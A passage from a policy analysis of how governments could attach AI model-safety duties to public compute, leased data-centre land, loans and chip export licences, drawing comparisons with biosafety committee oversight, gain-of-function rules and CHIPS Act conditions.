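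Only about half of the private companies doing this research had registered a committee, and most of those had done so voluntarily. The registered companies often followed the rules more closely than public institutions did: 73% had adopted emergency plans, compared with 41% of public-sector committees. The companies that volunteered were probably the more careful ones, so their record is weak evidence of how the unregistered half behaved.

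Committees also missed some of the work they were supposed to review. About 35% of public-sector committee heads and 26% of private-sector ones thought it at least somewhat likely that research needing approval was going on without their knowledge. GAO then checked 25 universities where researchers had told it they were considering releasing engineered organisms outdoors. At 16, the committee head had reviewed no such proposal and did not expect one in the next two years.

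In June 1987, a professor at Montana State University put altered bacteria into 14 elm trees to test a treatment for Dutch elm disease, although the Environmental Protection Agency had told him that he needed its approval first. He had also not answered a letter from the biosafety committee asking who was using recombinant DNA. Newspapers quoted him as calling the release "civil disobedience" and saying he didn't want a review to disrupt his schedule. The committee later concluded that the NIH guidelines probably didn't cover his bacteria, though the agency's rules did. The university reprimanded him, and the agency required a co-sponsor and prior committee review for his future applications. An agency official admitted that these sanctions were mild but said nothing more could be done.

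Later evidence is less favourable to the committees. In 2004 the activist Edward Hammond asked 390 of them for their minutes, which they were supposed to provide on request. Many refused, and some seemed inactive. Researchers surveyed hundreds of committees in 2002, 2007 and 2010, and found many that did not train their members or that approved work without the full committee's input. In the 2010 survey, nearly 30 institutions had no formal process for ensuring that the relevant experiments were reviewed.

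NIH does sometimes intervene. After it found that Virginia Tech's committee was not working properly, the committee had to review all the relevant research on campus again. NIH also once ran site visits to improve compliance. But an NIH official told Undark that the agency doesn't audit committees, because auditing "isn't really our role as a funder". UKRI could easily end up in the same position, since its staff are there to choose and support research.

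The sanction has led most institutions to set up committees, but not all of the committees work. It is also hard to tell how much harm they have prevented. GAO called the safety record of recombinant DNA research exemplary but warned that the committees may not deserve the credit, because many scientists thought the technique posed little risk in the first place.

NIH is now trying to fix some of these weaknesses. Its grant terms require committees to publish the minutes of every meeting held since June 2025. In August 2026, NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposed replacing the guidelines with a policy on all biohazards that affect human health, including unmodified germs. According to NIH's summary of the changes, institutions would publish their incident reports and give NIH a written assurance of compliance every four years, and a single committee member could approve some kinds of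 low-risk work. Single-member approval would suit a public cluster well, because one biologist could clear most applications that mention viral data and send only the worrying ones to a panel.

### Dangerous pathogens and private money

Research that could make a germ more dangerous faces stricter conditions, but these have changed repeatedly. In 2024 the US government published a policy that combined its rules on research open to misuse with those on pathogens that could cause a pandemic if enhanced. Universities prepared for it to take effect on 6 May 2025. On 5 May President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 120 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The officials missed the deadline, and Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had reviewed drafts for NIH, told the magazine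 Reason (2025) that he saw no practical reason for the delay.

The replacement, the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), is dated 20 July 2026, more than ten months after the deadline. It bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, meaning work that could seriously damage society and that gives a germ or toxin certain harmful properties, such as spreading more easily, resisting treatment or infecting new hosts. A new independent body reviews any project that might fall under the ban, normally within 90 days, before any agency can fund it.

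The policy also addresses relabelling. Researchers must state in writing whether their work might fall under the ban, and the review body may audit up to a quarter of the "no" answers each year. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its current funding and be barred from federal life-science money for up to five years. *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects*, a law firm analysis on Mondaq, adds that a false certification could bring a claim under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover up to three times its losses. A funder of compute could similarly check the files of a random sample of applicants who said they would use no hazardous data.

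The new system was still incomplete in late 2026. The policy gave agencies until 18 October to create the review body and until mid-November to issue guidance to institutions, which then had until mid-January 2027 to set up their own review panels. An earlier suspension of potentially dangerous projects continues until the agencies finish their work. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) reports that 40 projects suspended in 2025 remained on hold, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter rules, said the policy was uncertain enough to turn out too loose or too strict. A vague question about "dangerous models" could also hold up projects in Bristol, while a named list of viruses would be much easier to apply.

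Privately funded research is the largest gap. The U.S. Government policy says that stopping all dangerous gain-of-function research would take a new law. A university with federal life-science funding must look for such work among its privately funded projects and report it once a year. For a company with no federal funding, the policy only strongly encourages something similar and warns that ignoring it may affect the company's chances of federal money later. That company is in much the same position as a developer who rents chips from a commercial cloud and never applies for public compute.

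Institutions may also go beyond what a funder requires. *Bridging biosafety and biosecurity gaps*, a survey of American institutions, found that public and non-profit ones were more likely than for-profit companies to review experiments that the earlier policy on research that could be misused did not cover. If AI developers behave similarly, a condition on public compute will have the greatest effect on the groups that were already most willing to be careful.

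Another gap matters more for the medicine team. The 2026 policy doesn't prohibit purely computational work, even the design of new biological agents, unless it involves a foreign country, institution or person on a restricted list. An American version of the team could train its model and use it to design a more transmissible virus without breaking the ban. The ban would apply once someone sought federal money to make the virus in a laboratory. A condition on public compute could cover the earlier design stage, which the biology rules deliberately left open.

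### Chip factories and the power to reclaim money

The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 tests whether large companies will accept conditions that restrict their business elsewhere. It offered $39 billion to companies that built chip factories in the United States. Recipients had to agree not to significantly expand chip production in China or a few other countries for ten years. If a recipient broke the agreement, the Commerce Department could reclaim the whole award.

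The department proposed detailed limits in March 2023 and finalized them that September, after companies and foreign governments commented. Recipients could expand an existing plant's capacity in those countries by at most 5% for advanced chips or 10% for older ones. South Korea asked for 10% for advanced chips too, but didn't get it. But the department dropped its proposal to treat any deal of $100,000 or more as significant, and set the threshold in each company's contract instead.

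TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix all had factories in China, and all three signed award agreements in late 2024. The awards ranged from $458 million for SK Hynix to $6.6 billion for TSMC, so the companies evidently thought the money was worth the restriction. The restriction was easier to accept because they could keep their existing Chinese plants running, and American export controls already limited what they could install there. By the end of 2025 the department had not publicly reclaimed an award over expansion in China, which could mean that the threat deterred companies from expanding or that little time had passed.

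The government also gave up conditions when it wanted something else. In August 2025 it agreed to take a stake of about 10% in Intel, mostly in exchange for grants it had promised but not yet paid. Intel announced that the terms for reclaiming money and sharing profits would no longer apply to the $2.2 billion it had already received. The limit on expansion in China is in the statute, so a new contract should not have removed it. A safety duty found only in a start-up's compute contract would not have that protection if Sovereign AI later wanted a better deal on the company's shares.

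### What the law lets a funder demand

An American agency needs authority from Congress to set conditions on its grants, either in a specific clause or through a general power over them. In 2025 King County, Washington, and other local governments challenged new conditions on immigration and diversity in federal housing and transport grants. A federal judge in Seattle blocked the conditions while the case continued, finding that the agencies had probably exceeded their authority. NSF has broad powers over its awards, but a sentence on model safety in the CREATE AI Act would make a testing requirement much easier to defend.

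Even Congress is limited in the conditions it can attach to public money. Under the doctrine of unconstitutional conditions, the government may not require people to give up a constitutional right in exchange for a benefit, even if it was free to refuse them the benefit. The leading modern case is *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013), in which the Supreme Court struck down a requirement that groups receiving American money to fight HIV abroad adopt a policy opposing prostitution. The Court distinguished between conditions that define what the money is for and conditions that use the money to control speech outside the programme.

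Requiring users to test a model trained on the public cluster fits easily within the programme. Requiring a start-up to publicly support AI regulation would almost certainly be unlawful. An NIH-style rule covering the whole university is less clear, because it reaches work that the cluster didn't support. However, in *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006), the Supreme Court upheld a law that denied federal funds to a whole university if any part of it refused equal access to military recruiters. The Court reasoned that Congress could have required the access directly. Congress could probably also require safety tests of dangerous biological models directly, so a funding condition requiring those tests would have a good chance of being upheld.

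Limits on release are the most open to legal challenge, because publishing research is speech. In *Stanford University v. Sullivan* (1991), a federal judge found it unconstitutional for an NIH contract for artificial heart research to let officials stop the researchers from publishing preliminary results, partly because the restriction was so vague. The ruling is from a trial court and didn't involve a dangerous technology, but it suggests that a contract should specify which test results would delay a model's release, and for how long, instead of leaving this to an official.

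In September 2025 a federal judge in Boston ruled that the Trump administration had unlawfully cut Harvard's research funding, partly in retaliation for protected speech. A month earlier, in a case about NIH grants, the Supreme Court indicated that researchers who want terminated grants restored must generally go to a specialised claims court. A research group might therefore win its case over a cancelled GPU allocation long after its project had collapsed.

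In Britain, the main constraint is the Subsidy Control Act 2022, which requires a subsidy to serve a specific policy objective, be proportionate and be no larger than necessary. These tests apply to the free compute, not to the safety duty, so asking a firm for a risk assessment raises no obvious problem. But if UKRI paid for the firm's virology test, the payment might be a further subsidy and count towards the firm's subsidy limit. Like any British public body, UKRI must also act rationally and within its powers.

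EU law requires the Union's own measures to go no further than necessary to achieve their aims. Requiring a virology review would therefore be fairly easy to justify for EuroHPC users with hazardous data, but hard to justify for all users. EU state-aid rules, like the British ones, mostly deal with how much help a company gets.

### When a user would stay

A user who could afford to rent chips has a financial reason to stay on the public cluster if

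GPU-hours × rental price > cost of the safety duties + cost of the delay.

In late 2025, specialist cloud companies advertised Nvidia's H100 at roughly $2 to $3 an hour, and the largest clouds often charged more. The $2 assumed so far is at the low end, so leaving may cost more than it appears.

Suppose the full set of duties costs $46,000, made up of $10,000 for the outside test assumed earlier, $30,000 for three months of a researcher's time at $120,000 a year, and $6,000 for an outside review committee. The committee figure is what companies paid per year for a hired biosafety committee in 2021, according to Undark. The table leaves out delay.

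| Project | GPU-hours | Value at $2 | Value at $4 | Would it stay under the full duties? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University class | 500 | $1,000 | $2,000 | No |
| Small firm with patients' notes | 20,000 | $40,000 | $80,000 | Only at the higher price |
| Average start-up request to Sovereign AI | 335,000 | $670,000 | $1.34 million | Yes |
| Medicine team | 1,000,000 | $2 million | $4 million | Yes |

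At $2 per GPU-hour, a project breaks even at 23,000 GPU-hours, so smaller projects would stay only if their duties were lighter. A paragraph that took the lecturer an hour to write would cost about $60.

Delay could easily cost more than the duties. If the medicine team were a company that spent $200,000 a month on salaries and rent, a three-month review would cost it $600,000, but it would still be about $1.35 million better off than if it had rented GPUs. It would rent GPUs instead if it expected the review to take longer than about ten months. A university group that can't afford to rent them would probably accept the duties whenever it thought the project was worth the trouble.

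Start-ups' demand for public compute suggests that a funder could lose some applicants and still have enough to choose from. Sovereign AI received 200 applications for 67 million GPU-hours in three months, and responded by doubling the compute available to the companies it supports. The requested hours would cost $134 million to rent at $2 an hour. If a safety review drove away a third of these applicants, Sovereign AI would still have requests for about 45 million hours.

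But those companies applied when none of Sovereign AI's four criteria concerned safety. Asking for free GPU-hours also takes very little effort, so some of them probably asked for more than they would ever pay for. The figures show high demand for free GPU-hours, but they are only weak evidence that the same companies would accept an outside test.

The calculation also doesn't hold for a team that expects its model to fail the test, because by complying it could lose the right to publish or sell a model worth far more than $2 million. Such a team would rather rent GPUs or leave the viral data out of its application.

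### Where the comparison with biology breaks down

NIH's conditions work partly because NIH is so large. Its budget was $46 billion when Undark wrote about the committees, and nearly every American research university depends on it. By comparison, the 8 million GPU-hours in UKRI's 2026 call would cost about $16 million to rent. A university could give up its share without much difficulty, so the threat of losing compute is a weak reason to set up a committee. UKRI could make the threat much stronger by attaching the duty to all its research funding, but it would then be regulating British universities' AI research in general, and the cost of a cluster would not be enough to justify that.

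A biologist who breaks NIH's rules still needs a laboratory and, in a year or two, another grant, but a start-up that has finished its model on the cluster may never need the funder again.

Biologists also know more about their hazards before they begin. A committee can look up a virus's risk group, which is based on how the virus has affected people, although NIH still calls risk assessment "ultimately a subjective process". Reviewers of AI models have no accepted list of this kind, and the medicine team can't look up what its model will be able to do. For that project, though, the reviewer could reasonably start by applying NIH's four risk groups to the viruses in the training data.

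## Private clusters built with public land, money or licences

Companies that train the most capable models have little reason to ask UKRI for GPU-hours, but they do need land, electricity and chips, and governments increasingly help them get all three. A hosted cluster is a privately owned cluster that depends on public land, money, power connections or licences. Hosted clusters matter because they can be very large. The former uranium plant at Paducah, Kentucky, is one of four sites where the US Department of Energy wants companies to build AI data centres. It could support up to 3 gigawatts of power generation, according to Perkins Coie's *Department of Energy Solicits Proposals for AI Data Centers and Co-located Power*. That is about 600 times what Isambard-AI draws. Safety conditions at such a site could apply to frontier developers that conditions on Isambard-AI would miss.

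Safety conditions are difficult to apply to the users of a hosted cluster because the government usually doesn't run it. As a landlord or licensor, the government can't read the job scheduler or close user accounts, and it may never deal directly with the company that trains the model.

### How a duty gets from the government to the tenant

Suppose the Energy Department leases land to a property company, which builds a data centre. A cloud company fills the building with chips and rents most of them to a frontier developer to train a model. The department wants outside evaluators to check, before release, whether the model helps people make biological weapons. Its only contract is the lease with the property company, so the lease needs a flow-down clause. This clause would require the property company to include the testing requirement in its contract with the cloud company, and the cloud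 company to include it in its contract with the developer.

American agencies already use such clauses for other purposes. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Request for Proposal No. DE-ORR-0037830* (2025) includes a clause on kickbacks among those the department may put in its leases at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. The leaseholder would have to repeat most of it in every subcontract. Although it is easy to copy a clause from one contract into the next, making it work for the last party in the chain is harder, for several reasons.

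A developer that uses the cluster may not count as a tenant. Subleases at Oak Ridge need the department's written approval, which it can withhold for "any justifiable reason". A developer that took over a whole building would presumably need that approval, but one that rented chips over the internet probably wouldn't, because it would be buying a service without occupying land. To cover such developers, the lease would have to mention computing customers expressly. It would also need a size limit, so that the cloud company didn't have to arrange virology tests for every small business that uses its servers.

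The conditions are also hard to enforce. If the developer releases its model without testing it, it breaks its contract with the cloud company, but that company may be reluctant to sue its largest customer. The department can usually act only against the property company. To let the department act against the developer too, the lease could require every large computing customer to sign a short agreement directly with the department.

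The penalty also has to be credible. A landlord's main threat is to end the lease, and at Oak Ridge the leaseholder would then have to demolish its buildings and restore the land, unless the government chose to keep the buildings. Officials are unlikely to end the lease on a data centre worth billions of dollars because one customer skipped a test. A fixed fine, or a requirement that the cloud company suspend that customer, would be more credible.

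Finally, if the clause covers only what happens on the site, the developer can train a model on the site, copy the weights to its own data centre and release the model from there. The duty therefore has to apply to any model trained on the site, wherever the developer later keeps it.

### The executive order of January 2025

The clearest attempt to attach duties of this kind to hosted clusters lasted six months. President Biden signed Executive Order 14141, *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025), on 14 January 2025, six days before he left office. It required the Defense and Energy Departments each to find, if possible, at least three sites where companies could build "frontier AI data centers". These were data centres that could produce, within a reasonable time, a model roughly matching the best of its day in performance or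 in the compute used to develop it. Companies would compete for leases, aim to start building by January 2026 and reach full capacity by the end of 2027. They could own what they built but would pay all the costs, including market rent for the land.

Applicants would have to describe the frontier training they planned for the site and their security measures, including controls on who and what could enter. Officials would choose among them by considering safety and security measures, finance, energy, experience, and whether the applicant's management could ensure "sound governance" of the work. This is similar to the application stage on a public cluster, except that the applicant might be planning the largest training run in the world.

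The leases would then impose security standards on buildings, equipment, supply chains and data. The standards expressly covered model weights that the company developed or stored on the site. NIST and its AI Safety Institute would choose the standards in consultation with defence, energy and intelligence officials. The Defense Department also had a year to write stricter rules, with penalties, for protecting the computing hardware on its own sites, and was to review them annually. The Energy Department was to impose much the same rules as far as the law allowed.

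Another clause required any company that owned or operated a frontier data centre on federal land to sign a memorandum of understanding with the AI Safety Institute. The memorandum would "facilitate collaborative research and evaluations" of models to assess risks to national security and other significant risks. It would cover every model "developed, acquired, modified, run, or stored at the site". A separate clause called for regular assessments of the national security implications of models developed on the sites.

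The evaluation clause had no compute threshold, so it covered small, dangerous models and borrowed models more simply than most AI policies have. It would have applied to a specialised biological model the size of Evo 2 if someone trained it at one of these sites, even though a model that size would fall below most of the thresholds in laws on developers. It would also have applied to an open model that a company had downloaded and fine-tuned for a few dollars.

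But the clause was weak in other ways. A memorandum of understanding is a promise to cooperate. The order set no pass mark, did not require the evaluations before release and gave the institute no power to hold back a model that did badly. The two departments had to include these terms only if they judged that doing so served national defence, national security or the public interest.

Here too, the contracts might not have bound the developer using the chips. The order let one company own a data centre and another operate it, and let them bring in partners and subcontractors. Its duties fell on "non-Federal parties", which it defined as private companies that had a contract with one of the two departments. A developer that only rented the chips might have had no such contract. The owner could then have promised to help evaluators study a model it had no right to access. To prevent this,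 the lease would have had to bar the owner from renting large numbers of chips to any customer that had not agreed to be evaluated.

### What replaced it

President Trump revoked the order on 23 July 2025, in a single sentence of its replacement, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025). The White House complained in *President Donald J. Trump Accelerates Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025) that the old order would have burdened data centres with "pages of DEI and climate requirements". The climate complaint had some basis, since leaseholders would have had to buy enough new clean power to match their electricity use hour by hour. The revocation also removed the security and evaluation clauses.

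The new order told the Commerce Department to start a programme of financial support, which could include loans, grants, tax incentives and agreements to buy a project's output, according to the copy in Ballotpedia's *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025). Data centres that add more than 100 megawatts of electricity demand qualify.

The U.S. Department of Energy announced its four sites that same month: Paducah, Oak Ridge, Idaho National Laboratory and Savannah River in South Carolina. It did not issue its first request for proposals, for Idaho, until September, so no company at the four sites had to decide whether to accept the Biden terms. The sites therefore provide no evidence of whether frontier developers would have signed.

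The October 2025 version of the Oak Ridge request for proposals shows how the landlord's priorities changed.

| Type of duty | Executive Order 14141 | Oak Ridge request for proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Security | Standards for buildings, equipment and data, including model weights | Energy Department security requirements for development and construction |
| Ownership | Report investors and exclude any that officials reject | Majority American ownership; checks for foreign influence throughout the lease |
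| Energy | New clean power to match use hour by hour | New generation, or a plan to work with a new project in the region |
| Safety of AI models | Evaluations with the AI Safety Institute; regular national-security assessments | None in the general lease requirements or the list of possible mandatory clauses |

Under the ownership rules, leaseholders must update their disclosures of foreign connections within 15 business days of learning of a change. One possible clause would also require them to warn the department before anyone from a "foreign country of concern" gets remote access to the project's equipment. The department can end the lease over a risk that can't be sufficiently reduced, and the leaseholder cannot appeal. These powers would be very useful for model safety if the department applied them to dangerous abilities as well as foreign influence.

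A leaseholder may also have detailed duties such as surveying the vegetation, controlling invasive plants and writing a wildfire plan, so the department can't easily object that a lease is the wrong place for rules about what happens on the land. A better objection would be that the department knows how to inspect land but has few people who can evaluate an AI model.

The department could still add an evaluation duty. It states that its list of lease requirements is incomplete, and it reserves the right to impose any others needed to comply with laws, regulations and its own policies. A new department policy on evaluating models might therefore be enough to add the duty. The companies it selects must also negotiate their leases, which Perkins Coie expects to be complex, so the final terms may differ considerably from those in the request.

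Bidders have little reason to volunteer safety conditions on their users. At Oak Ridge, the factors that count most are what the government gets in return and whether the bidder can pay for the project, while the project's description and the plan for carrying it out count least. A company that offered to let evaluators test its tenants' models would have no obvious advantage over a rival that offered more rent.

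Rent for land at Idaho National Laboratory is mainly cash, but companies may offer payment in kind and may discuss giving the Department of Energy computing time (McDonald, Greenberg and colleagues, 2025, *DOE Opportunity to Lease INL Land for AI Data Centers*). Such a deal could provide more compute for safety research. If a leaseholder with 100,000 chips gave 1% of its chip time to government evaluators, the evaluators would get about 8.8 million GPU-hours a year, more than UKRI offered to everyone in its 2026 open access call. This would not require anyone to trace a clause through three contracts, and the leaseholder would lose only a little income.

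### Lux: a shared machine with hours for sale

The Energy Department has much more control over Lux, an AI cluster of more than 4,000 chips at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, next to the Oak Ridge land. The chip company AMD is investing in Lux jointly with the department. Jon Peddie Research's *Super duper computer AMD does it again* puts the public and private investment in Lux and Discovery, a larger machine due in 2028, at $1 billion. The laboratory provides the site, and the companies design, build and help finance the machines. StorageReview's *AMD's Lux Becomes the First Genesis Mission Supercomputer* gives October 2026 as the expected start of the first funded projects.

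The Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility, the part of the laboratory that operates Lux for the department, splits the machine's 3.5 million node-hours a year (28 million GPU-hours, at eight GPUs per node) equally between the Genesis Mission and paid use. AMD will use some of the paid half for development and testing and offer a portion to new partners, public or private.

The published terms for paying users are mostly commercial. Customers pay the department's standard rate for its user facilities and must buy at least 175,000 node-hours for six months. Projects can start in any month and last up to five years. Jobs can run on a single node or nearly the whole machine. Lux has the same level of security controls as Frontier, the laboratory's leading supercomputer, so customers can work with export-controlled software and data.

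The smallest purchase is 1.4 million GPU-hours, the most that UKRI would give one project at Bristol in 2026, and Lux's chips are faster than Bristol's. The facility advertises 5 × 10^15 operations per second per chip for training with 8-bit numbers. If 16-bit training runs at half that speed and achieves 40% utilisation, the smallest purchase supplies about 5 × 10^24 FLOP, and two of them reach the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The entire half of Lux reserved for paying users could supply about 5 × 10^25 FLOP in a year.

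The medicine team could therefore train a model larger than Evo 2 on Lux with the smallest purchase, if it had the money. The facility's public description of the paid service doesn't mention testing customers' models or reviewing what they plan to train. A customer's user agreement may include such duties, and staff can ask about testing and training plans when they discuss each application before a project begins.

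Lux is the easiest of these clusters to impose a condition on, because the laboratory runs the machine. The laboratory can write a duty into the user agreement, check the scheduler's records and stop a job, without relying on a property company to pass the condition on. For the Genesis half, the U.S. Department of Energy also has its own funding agreements. Its *Sample OT and Project Agreements for DE FOA 0003612* is a template for these, and a duty to test biological models could be added there.

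A public operator that depends on sales has some of the same reasons to be lenient as a commercial cloud. AMD helped to pay for Lux partly to show customers what its chips can do, and it will work with the new partners who use some of the paid hours. It might object to a review that made those hours harder to sell. The facility advertises that no other system offers so many chips without a long-term reservation, so it too wants customers.

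At the department's user facilities, customers who pay for proprietary work normally keep their results to themselves. A company whose model failed a safety test could therefore withhold the model without breaking the duty to publish that academic users have.

### Gigafactories, Growth Zones and chip licences

The EU plans "AI gigafactories", clusters of around 100,000 advanced chips that companies and governments would fund together. An amendment to the EuroHPC regulation allows the EU to help pay for them in return for computing time. 100,000 chips as fast as an H100, running at 40% utilisation, would reach 10^25 FLOP in about three days. Almost any serious training run of a general-purpose model on a whole gigafactory would therefore fall under the AI Act's existing requirements for the developer to test the model and reduce systemic risks.

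So the EU has less need than the United States for a flow-down clause on general-purpose models. A clause would add most for systems that the Act may leave out, such as a narrow biological model or one built solely for scientific research. EuroHPC could fairly easily impose the clause on users of the EU's share of computing time. For the private share, the consortium would have to pass it on to its customers through a chain of contracts much like the one in the Oak Ridge example. The natural place to require this would be the call for proposals, so that the consortium could plan for it before signing up customers. Rules on energy use, cybersecurity or non-European ownership would not replace the clause, since a secure, efficient, European-owned cluster can still be used to train a dangerous model.

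Britain's AI Growth Zones offer developers faster planning decisions and better access to electricity. The first is at Culham in Oxfordshire, on land owned by the UK Atomic Energy Authority, a public body. As landlord there, the government could put an evaluation duty into a lease. In zones on private land, the government may have no contract with the data centre.

Planning permission is a poor substitute for a lease as a way to impose safety conditions. In England, a planning condition has to be relevant to planning and to the development, so it suits limits on noise or water use. A council that made permission depend on virology tests of a tenant's model would probably lose in court, and few councils could judge the results. If the government can negotiate support with a developer individually, such as money or cheaper electricity, the support agreement is a better place for the safety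 duty.

When Britain pays for researchers or small firms to use a commercial cloud, it is a customer, so it can write duties into its contract with the cloud company and into its award to each user. Using the award is simpler because the duties don't have to pass through the cloud company. Either way, they cover only the hours that the government pays for. Even the £250 million that Sovereign AI plans to spend on cloud credits would give it little say over what the cloud company's other customers train.

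The United States has influence over clusters in the Gulf that it neither owns nor hosts, because they depend on American chips. In November 2025 the Commerce Department announced that it would let G42, in the United Arab Emirates, and Humain, in Saudi Arabia, each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. Both companies had to meet security and reporting requirements. American law generally keeps the details of individual export licences confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether any licence includes terms about AI models.

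The known requirements, like the export rule of November 2026, are security and ownership duties meant mainly to keep the chips and their computing power away from China. A company owned by an emirate could still train a hazardous biological model on a secure cluster without giving any Chinese customer access to it.

A licence could include a safety duty, though, and a licensor would have more chances than a landlord to check compliance, because a data centre needs land once but needs new chips every few years to stay competitive. Each application for more chips lets the Commerce Department ask whether the company kept its earlier promises. Using that power for model safety would conflict with the American aim of exporting AI technology. VOA reported that President Trump signed an order in July 2025 to promote exports of complete American AI packages, including chips, models and cybersecurity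 measures. A government trying to win customers for its technology has some reason to keep the terms short.

### How a voluntary standard could become a duty

In 2026 NIST produced a draft on the security of AI data centres, Special Publication 800-239. Private companies don't have to follow NIST's guidance, but a contract can require them to. Executive Order 14141 would have used this method, with NIST identifying suitable security standards and the two departments requiring them in their leases.

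A landlord today could do the same in one sentence, by requiring the leaseholder to follow the final version of the NIST publication and to make its large computing customers follow the parts that apply to them. The landlord would also have to specify whether later revisions count. Without them, the cluster could run under an outdated standard for most of its life, but including them would commit the leaseholder to unpredictable costs over a lease of ten years or more, and its lenders may object. A reasonable compromise would give the leaseholder a year or two to adopt each revision and let it request an exception where the cost was disproportionate.

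Loan agreements, chip licences and cloud contracts could all refer to the same document. Companies that deal with several governments could then prepare one set of evidence, and each agency would not have to write its own security rules.

Such a security standard reduces some of the danger from AI models by making their weights harder to steal. This matters a great deal if a model can help someone make a weapon. But locks and firewalls don't show what a model can do or stop its owner from publishing it. Governments could require evaluations in the same way if NIST or another body published a test that contracts could refer to. There is no agreed test yet for the medicine team's kind of model.

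### When the government can bargain

A host government has the most power to set terms before construction starts, when a developer that wants the land has an incentive to agree and the government can still choose another bidder. Once they have signed, the government can't normally add a duty the lease doesn't allow for. The department expects development at Oak Ridge to take six to 18 months, construction one to two years and operation at least ten, so a duty left out of the lease could be missing for more than a decade.

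The developer also has less bargaining power after construction, because it can't move the data centre and can no longer walk away cheaply. An evaluation duty already in the lease is then easier to enforce, because the developer has a lot to lose. But a developer that foresees this will bargain hard over vague clauses at the start. It will want to know which models are covered, who tests them, how long testing may take and what happens if a model fails.

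How much a government can ask of developers depends on what it offers them. At its Idaho site, the US Department of Energy offers little besides land. Developers must find their own electricity, water rights and fibre connection, according to Hogan Lovells' *DOE opens the door to AI data centers and energy projects*, and they pay rent and build everything themselves. If the department added a duty a company strongly disliked, the company might well choose private land in Texas instead.

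The department's loans give it more bargaining power than its land does. Its Loan Programs Office can lend up to 80% of the eligible costs of an energy project for as long as 30 years, and energy infrastructure that supports data centres can qualify. The office sets conditions that borrowers must meet before it pays out and monitors the project for the life of the loan, so an annual statement that large customers' models had been evaluated would add little paperwork. The department can't always combine loans with land, because a project that gets federal land at a below-market rent may face restrictions on its loan.

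A government has less power to set safety conditions when developers can build elsewhere. A developer that dislikes the terms at Oak Ridge can approach a state government, a British Growth Zone or a company in Abu Dhabi, each of which can try to attract it with fewer conditions. The worry that start-ups would leave Britain applies more strongly to frontier developers, because they already build in several countries and have lawyers to compare the offers.

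Still, a developer has to weigh the duty against everything else it wants from a site, and speed is probably one of its highest priorities. At $2 per GPU-hour, 100,000 idle chips cost $4.8 million a day, so a site that can supply power a month earlier is worth about $144 million more. A rule that made the developer wait for permission before each training run could easily cost that much. An evaluation before release wouldn't leave the chips idle, because the developer could train something else in the meantime, but a delayed launch could still cost it sales.

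Frontier developers also do much of this testing already. The EU and California impose duties on them, and most of the largest American companies have signed the White House accord. A lease clause that accepted those tests and gave government evaluators access to the model would add little work for such a company. It would add more for a new, untested developer, and the landlord knows least about that kind of tenant.

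Host governments could reduce competition among themselves by agreeing on a short common clause. The United States would be the most important participant, because it controls exports of the chips that the other hosts need. If it asked for the same evaluation in its own leases and in its chip licences, a developer couldn't avoid the test by moving from Tennessee to Abu Dhabi. The developer could still build on private land in the United States, where no lease or export licence would apply and only a law on developers could require the test.
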